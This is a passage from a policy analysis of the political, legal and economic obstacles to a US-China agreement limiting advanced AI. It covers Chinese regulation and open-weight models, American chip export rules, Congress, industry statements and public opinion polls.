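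The PLA may be drawn to using AI in command because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Its own newspapers have long complained that some commanders can't judge a situation, make operational decisions or handle surprises. Software that combines reports from many sensors and suggests a plan could make up for some of that inexperience. It would also help the PLA act before American forces could, and that speed is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives officers time to question the software's plan.

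China's armed forces also have reasons to accept limits on military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on the subject in 2024 and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The party also insists on absolute control of the army, so its leaders have little wish to let a machine start a war. They would give up little by promising human control over major decisions, but much more if the promise covered targeting or battlefield advice.

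Secrecy is a separate problem. China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, partly because a smaller force is safer if the enemy doesn't know where it is or how many missiles it has. PLA officers probably think about military computing the same way. If a treaty covered only civilian data centres, Washington would suspect that China had moved the forbidden work to military ones. Including military data centres would require the PLA to reveal its weaknesses to a stronger rival.

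### Political control of information

Chinese regulators treat a model's political answers as a safety matter. Under technical requirements that TC260 issued in 2024, developers test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with threats to the political system. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The party would not want foreign inspectors to read those questions or the lists of filtered material, because they show in detail what it fears. Joint testing would therefore have to avoid political content, for example by covering only biology and hacking.

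Security officials also see foreign AI as a political threat. Chen warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security, The Korea Times reported. Officials who share this view have reason to want strong Chinese models that keep foreign ones out, and to be wary of the contacts that a deal would require. In mid-2026 officials discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, which would frighten engineers who might otherwise talk to foreign inspectors.

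The same controls would make a deal easier to enforce inside China. A government that can order companies to submit to tests and can restrict their staff's travel can also order those companies to stop a training run. Beijing would have difficulty proving to Washington that it had done so.

### What open-weight models bring China

Publishing model weights made Chinese AI popular worldwide even though it trailed American models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. A company with the second-best product will struggle to charge a premium for it but can win many users by giving it away. Publishing weights also eases China's chip shortage, because foreign users run the model on their own hardware. The developer earns nothing directly from those users but hopes to make money from paid services, cloud computing and its reputation.

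Downloaded models appeal to other governments because nobody can take them away. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but the episode gave every foreign customer a reason to prefer a model that runs on their own computers. Open models also make Xi's promises to developing countries more credible, because not all of those countries can afford the best American services.

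A deal that limited their release would deprive Chinese companies of their easiest route to foreign users, some of whom would move to American services. China would also lose influence, because its diplomats would have less to offer the members of WAICO.

### The discussion of restricting access

Beijing has considered giving up part of this advantage anyway. In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, three people told Reuters. Officials from the state planning agency attended. The limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

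Chinese legal experts had proposed something similar at a roundtable in May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would be barred from publishing the most sensitive frontier models, or allowed to offer them only inside China. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, suggested grading models by how capable they are and how far they could spread, according to AI Safety in China.

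The proposals combine the two aims that Rebecca Arcesati distinguished, making models safer and keeping Chinese know-how from leaking abroad. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The News International that China would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous. But the meetings took place alongside investigations of start-ups that had moved abroad and new rules on overseas investment, which suggests that protecting technology was at least as important as safety.

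Beijing also lacks the means to apply a safety limit well. Liao and Zhang did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capability could quickly change that. They found that China had no adequate way to assess the risks of open models or track how they spread, and called for a permanent centre to do both. Without such a centre, the government could not tell which models should stay closed or show Washington that it had chosen honestly.

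A limit on publishing dangerous models may become easier for Beijing to accept. Kendra Schaefer notes in DigiChina's forum that rising training costs make closed, paid models more tempting for companies. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models to make more money, Beijing would lose little by promising that they wouldn't publish dangerous ones. Each company might prefer a common rule, because it could then close its own model without losing users to a Chinese competitor that stayed open.

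### Chinese advocates of limits

The best-known Chinese advocates are scientists and scholars with official connections. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who leads an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance, complained on the same panel that existing agreements were fragmented. MIRI also lists Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who wants the two countries to cooperate on existential risks, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

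Some of these experts have access to China's top leaders. Xi exchanged letters with Yao in 2024, and a network of such experts can put ideas in front of officials who would never read a foreign petition. But access is weak evidence of influence, since Xi may value Yao mainly for training computer scientists.

Their influence is easier to see in standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting he called for efforts to anticipate frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. The committee's published priorities for 2026 included agent safety, guardrails and data protection, but not limits on model size.

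Chinese legal scholars want a future AI law to cover extreme risks. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed that developers monitor and prevent catastrophes that could follow from loss of control, and a group at China University of Political Science and Law has made similar proposals. According to AI Safety in China, if the country passes a national AI law, it is now more likely to cover such risks. Both groups mostly want monitoring, early warning and emergency plans, which the government already favours.

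Prominent experts also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor, warns that the threat of AI helping someone make biological or chemical weapons has risen from low to medium, but he expects truly autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years. An official who accepted both judgments would support testing models for dangerous knowledge but see no urgent need to cap training. If the leadership rejects these experts' advice, they have no elections or independent press through which to pressure it.

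### Chinese public opinion

The most detailed survey covers only students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 of them in April 2024 through online forums restricted to current students, and paid each respondent a small sum. The table compares their results with surveys of American adults that they cite. The samples and some of the wording differ, so only the large gaps mean much.

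| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 58–61% (YouGov, 2023) |
| AI does more good than harm | 80% | 35% (Ipsos, 2022) |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% (Rethink Priorities, 2023) |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely (YouGov, 2023) |

Among the students, 43% opposed the pause, but 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The students seem to want rules and cooperation more than a halt. A separate poll of Chinese respondents by Zeng's Center for Long-Term AI found a similar pattern. In that poll, 27% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models, while 91% wanted mandatory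 safety rules for models used in public services.

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed a broader sample of 2,036 Chinese adults, who matched the population in age, gender and education. These respondents leaned towards safety over innovation, but a result that large could appear by chance about 7% of the time if they had no preference, so it falls short of the usual standard of evidence. People in the other six countries clearly preferred safety. Chinese respondents did prefer that governments rather than companies set the rules.

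*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws on a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China. Respondents were asked about six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal tasks to weapons that kill without human approval. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, so a pledge of human control would probably be popular in China. Across the whole sample, though, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see it as a strategic necessity.

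Respondents to Chinese surveys also may not answer candidly. Corvino and Li's respondents gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, and may have chosen answers that the government would like, especially on regulation and cooperation with the United States. High figures for optimism are also hard to interpret. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a Stanford report in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents, and less than 45% of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. It argues that many Chinese people embrace new technology because they are afraid of being left behind. More than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in state companies by the end of 1999, and many people concluded that no one would help those who failed to adapt. Someone who learns to use AI out of that fear may call it beneficial and still be glad to see it slow down.

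Public opinion can't force Xi to accept limits on AI or stop him from accepting them, but it may affect how hard they would be to justify. The support for state regulation suggests that he could impose rules on Chinese companies without much resistance. A treaty would be harder to justify. Chinese schoolchildren learn that foreign powers humiliated China after it fell behind in technology, so Xi would have to explain why accepting a limit while the United States was ahead would not repeat that mistake.

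## Obstacles to a deal in Washington

Trump wants to talk to China about AI but opposes most of what the talks could produce. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence) (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Yet the Chinese foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). In September he had agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)).

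These positions are compatible as long as the talks place no burden on American companies. Exchanging test methods, for instance, doesn't slow anyone's training. Trump also doesn't object to every international text on AI. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, which calls on governments to guard AI but not to limit it.

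The talks would conflict with Trump's position once they required something of AI developers. An incident channel works poorly if companies don't have to report accidents, and a shared test is of little use if companies can skip it. Fixing either problem would require a domestic rule, and Trump's objection to "anything to control" AI would seem to apply to such a rule as much as to a UN regulator. His reported remark to Fox News that both leaders want regulations suggests that he may be more flexible than his speech implies.

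### Treaty, executive agreement or promise

American law offers several ways to make an agreement with China, and they differ less in how long they last than one might expect.

| Route | What it needs | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Consent of two-thirds of the senators present | Give notice under its withdrawal clause |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | An ordinary law, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate | Give notice, though the law stays until Congress repeals it |
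| Executive agreement by the president alone | A power he already has under the Constitution or existing law | Give notice |
| Political commitment | A public promise | Stop keeping it |

A treaty would need 67 Senate votes if every senator voted. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia by 71 to 26 in 2010, but rejected the nuclear test ban by 48 to 51 in 1999. Democrats will control the new Senate but hold less than two-thirds of its seats, so a treaty would also need many Republican votes. Trump might win those votes more easily than a Democratic president could. Richard Nixon, who had made his name as an anti-communist, won the Senate's consent to a missile defence treaty with the Soviet Union by 88 to 2 in 1972.

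Nixon instead submitted that year's companion agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers, to both houses of Congress, and they approved it by joint resolution. A federal arms control law still requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States binds itself to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could argue over whether a binding rule on human involvement in military decisions would count as such a limit.

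The president could set up an incident channel on his own authority, as John F. Kennedy did with the Soviet hotline. A political commitment needs no approval, although since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress.

Requiring the Senate's consent makes it harder for the United States to join a treaty but does little to stop a later president from leaving it. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, senators sued him, and the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979. Later presidents have also left treaties without asking Congress, including the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But a president can't repeal a statute, so the most durable part of an American promise would be the domestic law that carried it out.

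### Why American companies would need a domestic law

A treaty could bind the United States without binding OpenAI or Google. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that an international obligation is enforceable as domestic law only if the treaty was meant to have that effect on its own or Congress passes a law to carry it out.

If Chinese or international inspectors were to enter American data centres, Congress would have to pass a law similar to the one it passed for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate consented to that convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law until October 1998. It applied the convention's bans to private persons and set procedures for inspecting private plants, including warrants when owners refused entry.

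Existing law gives presidents some power over AI. Export controls let Washington restrict foreigners' access to American technology, and in June it used them to make Anthropic block foreign users. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. That requirement did not limit training itself, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Courts might not let a president use such laws to ban training. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

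Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the government could not use it to stop a company that ignored its auditor and carried on with a dangerous training run. American negotiators therefore can't offer it to Beijing as a limit on American developers.

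### The rule of 16 November

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

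Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close that route. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the central test, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to a single site or several linked ones, anywhere in the world, and it can cover chips installed years before the data centre takes on a Chinese customer.

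Twelve million units is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a 90-day training run. This is more than twice the cap in MIRI's draft treaty but less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5. Chinese companies can still rent enough to serve customers and train medium-sized models. Renting a little at each of several unlinked sites would not let them train much larger models, because training one model across the sites would link them.

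The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and it lets Chinese companies keep renting chips inside the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so much of the effect will not show until February 2027. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule abolishes a Biden-era export control on AI model weights. Nobody had enforced that control, but it was one of the few federal rules written for models rather than chips.

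Some of Washington's partners have reason to be annoyed. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, except for American companies that file reports. The requirement came a day after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration.

### The H200 licences

While it closed one route, Washington had been making it easier to sell advanced chips to China. Trump cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, and in January BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Applicants had to show that exports would not reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified,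 With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the 25% tariff that Trump then placed on advanced chips imported for customers abroad.

In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the results. By 11 May, BIS had approved licences for 879,868 H200s and similar chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, about a quarter of what the companies had asked for, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 such chips, so the approved total would have been enough for 27 such runs at once.

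Few of the chips were delivered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped, the South China Morning Post reported, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The licences therefore added little to Chinese computing power, but they persuaded many in Congress that the administration could not be trusted with chip policy.

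### Treasury against Commerce

Bessent had wanted stricter controls for months. On 13 November he told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had supported blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, but that Commerce "has the pen". The Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) called his remarks an unusually public rebuke of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 12 November, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after reports of an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. China denies the spying allegation, and Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it illegally shipped chips to China.

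BIS then issued the rule, stating that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, said it was unprecedented for an agency to distance itself from its own rule. Trump explained the Megaspeed delay more gently, saying Lutnick may have wanted to avoid an escalation with China (UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*).

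Chinese officials can't easily tell what American policy is. According to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. Yet the administration had licensed hundreds of thousands of the more powerful H200s. A week later, Bessent said that the proper restrictions were in place and that older chips didn't need further limits.

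Bessent also leads the American side of the AI Dialogue. This could help, because he pushed the rule through and so has the standing to offer changes to it, but it could also make his Chinese counterparts wonder why he is asking for cooperation. Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributed the rule to domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, thought the Huang scandal had driven it, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If they are right, nobody designed the rule as a bargaining tool, although Washington could still use it as one.

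### Whether chip controls help or hurt a deal

Washington has traded export rules for Chinese concessions before. In November 2025 it suspended a rule that would have applied its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce ends, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). The Business Times describes a wider tacit bargain, in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. McGuire would go further and use export controls to widen the American lead until Beijing would rather accept limits than race.

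The United States has used export controls to obtain minerals and calmer trade relations, but not restraint in AI. In July 2025, the administration eased controls on an earlier Nvidia chip to gain leverage in trade talks (Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025)). Once Washington has made a concession in a deal over soybeans or rare earths, it cannot offer the same concession again in return for inspections of data centres.

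Critics say the controls damage the trust that a deal needs. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that the controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan. If China believed it had been promised no new restrictions, it learned from the November rule that concessions do not stop them. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and also asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. American officials answered that they were only closing loopholes.

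The leverage may also be shrinking. Shares in China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 9% on the day after the rule, as investors bet on demand for Chinese chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said Beijing's priority was to end its dependence on American technology within two or three years. McGuire's estimate of Chinese chip production suggests that this timeline is optimistic, but China is clearly trying to reduce that dependence.

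The rule did not wreck the summit or the trade truce, but it also produced no Chinese concession on AI, so neither argument holds in its strongest form. To use the controls as leverage, Washington would have to say which of them it would relax and what it wanted in return. By early December it had not done so publicly, so for now the controls slow China down without giving it a reason to agree to anything.

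### Congress after the midterms

Congress could make that offer impossible. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a chip export bill that the White House opposed (Roll Call, 2026). The bill would let Congress review sales of advanced chips the way it reviews arms sales, and would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win*, 2026). If that ban became law, a president could not lift it as part of a deal without going back to Congress.

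Security hawks in both parties are the most suspicious of China. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that selling H200s would "supercharge" Chinese military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as an overdue step to close loopholes.

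Hawks also point to the copying of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. A senator who believes this may ask why Chinese developers would respect a secret limit on training. The allegation is weaker evidence about whether Beijing would keep an agreement, because it concerns companies breaking another company's terms of service. But it does suggest that Chinese regulators can't or don't want to control such conduct.

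In November Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027, and many of them want the kind of domestic law an agreement would need. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting (The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). Bipartisan bills range from compulsory kill switches to bans on superintelligence (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence on the first day of the session, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed (MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*).

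Most such bills would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has described himself as "100% in favor" of super intelligence, could veto any that passed. Chip controls are much more likely to pass, and Crowell & Moring thought Congress might restrict exports even before the new members arrived. The most likely result is awkward for diplomacy, since Congress may pass the measures Beijing most resents but not the ones that would let Washington promise anything in return.

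Congress could still push the president to negotiate. The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy* suggests attaching conditions to funding or using the annual defence bill to demand talks on verifiable red lines. That might lead to more meetings, but it could not make a president who opposes limits agree to them.

### Chipmakers, laboratories and the calls to slow down

American companies want different things from a deal. Nvidia and AMD would gain from one that reopened the Chinese market and lose from one that capped the number of chips. They have had influence in Washington. In December 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia, lawmakers left limits on chip sales to China out of the annual defence bill, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). The Megaspeed affair has since made Nvidia's opposition to such limits harder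 to defend, although Huang has returned to his job.

Several leaders of AI labs called for a slowdown in September 2026. Dario Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

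Some of their employees have been more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that month, warning that AI could kill all humans. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", VOA reported.

These statements weaken the claim that American industry would fight any limit, but they fall far short of a deal. Outside evaluators can report on a training run without stopping it, and competitors who agreed among themselves to train less might break antitrust law unless the government gave them legal protection. The leading companies also have an interest in the terms. The tighter chip controls that Anthropic wants would protect its own lead, and an agreement that Beijing could accept would probably have to weaken that protection. It is unclear how many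 of the executives would still support a deal on those terms.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Voters are worried about AI, but some of them may have no view on a treaty with China. In one exit poll from November 2026, cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. NBC News found that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said the same, according to MeriTalk. Some of these voters may have been angry mainly about data centres' effect on electricity bills.

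Older surveys are more relevant. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs asks how the United States should deal with China's rise. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition against China, asked about safety and speed in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt superintelligence, asked when it should be built.

| Survey | Choice offered | Result |
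|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council, 2025 | "Friendly cooperation and engagement" with China, or actively working to limit its power | 53% chose cooperation, up from 40% in 2024 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% chose rules, 9% speed |
| Gallup, 2025 | Whether it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries | 79% said it was |
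| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | When superhuman AI should be developed | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |

Gallup found that most Americans would accept slower progress for the sake of safety, but most also want to stay ahead of other countries, and a deal with China might force them to choose. None of these questions covered whether they would accept a limit on American companies if inspectors could confirm that China was keeping to the same one. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans have no clear preference between national and international rules, which suggests that opinion on a treaty is not yet firm. A president could probably win support for an agreement, or turn many people against it by calling it a surrender to China.

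### The next president

Chinese negotiators have seen how quickly a new administration can reverse American AI policy. Biden published worldwide limits on AI chip exports a week before leaving office in January 2025. The Trump administration dropped them that May, two days before they were due to take effect, after complaints from chipmakers and foreign governments (ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

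Whoever takes office in January 2029 could reverse Trump's policy just as fast. A Democrat might want safety rules that Trump refuses, which gives Beijing some reason to wait. But a Democrat might also be stricter about chips, since Democrats have attacked the H200 licences as fiercely as Republican hawks have. Beijing may therefore prefer to settle chip questions with Trump and leave limits on training for later, while the United States would want the opposite order.

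A statute would make US commitments more likely to survive a change of president than a signed agreement would. If Congress required every large AI developer to report serious incidents and submit to outside tests, those requirements would still apply even if a later president cancelled the AI Dialogue's meetings.
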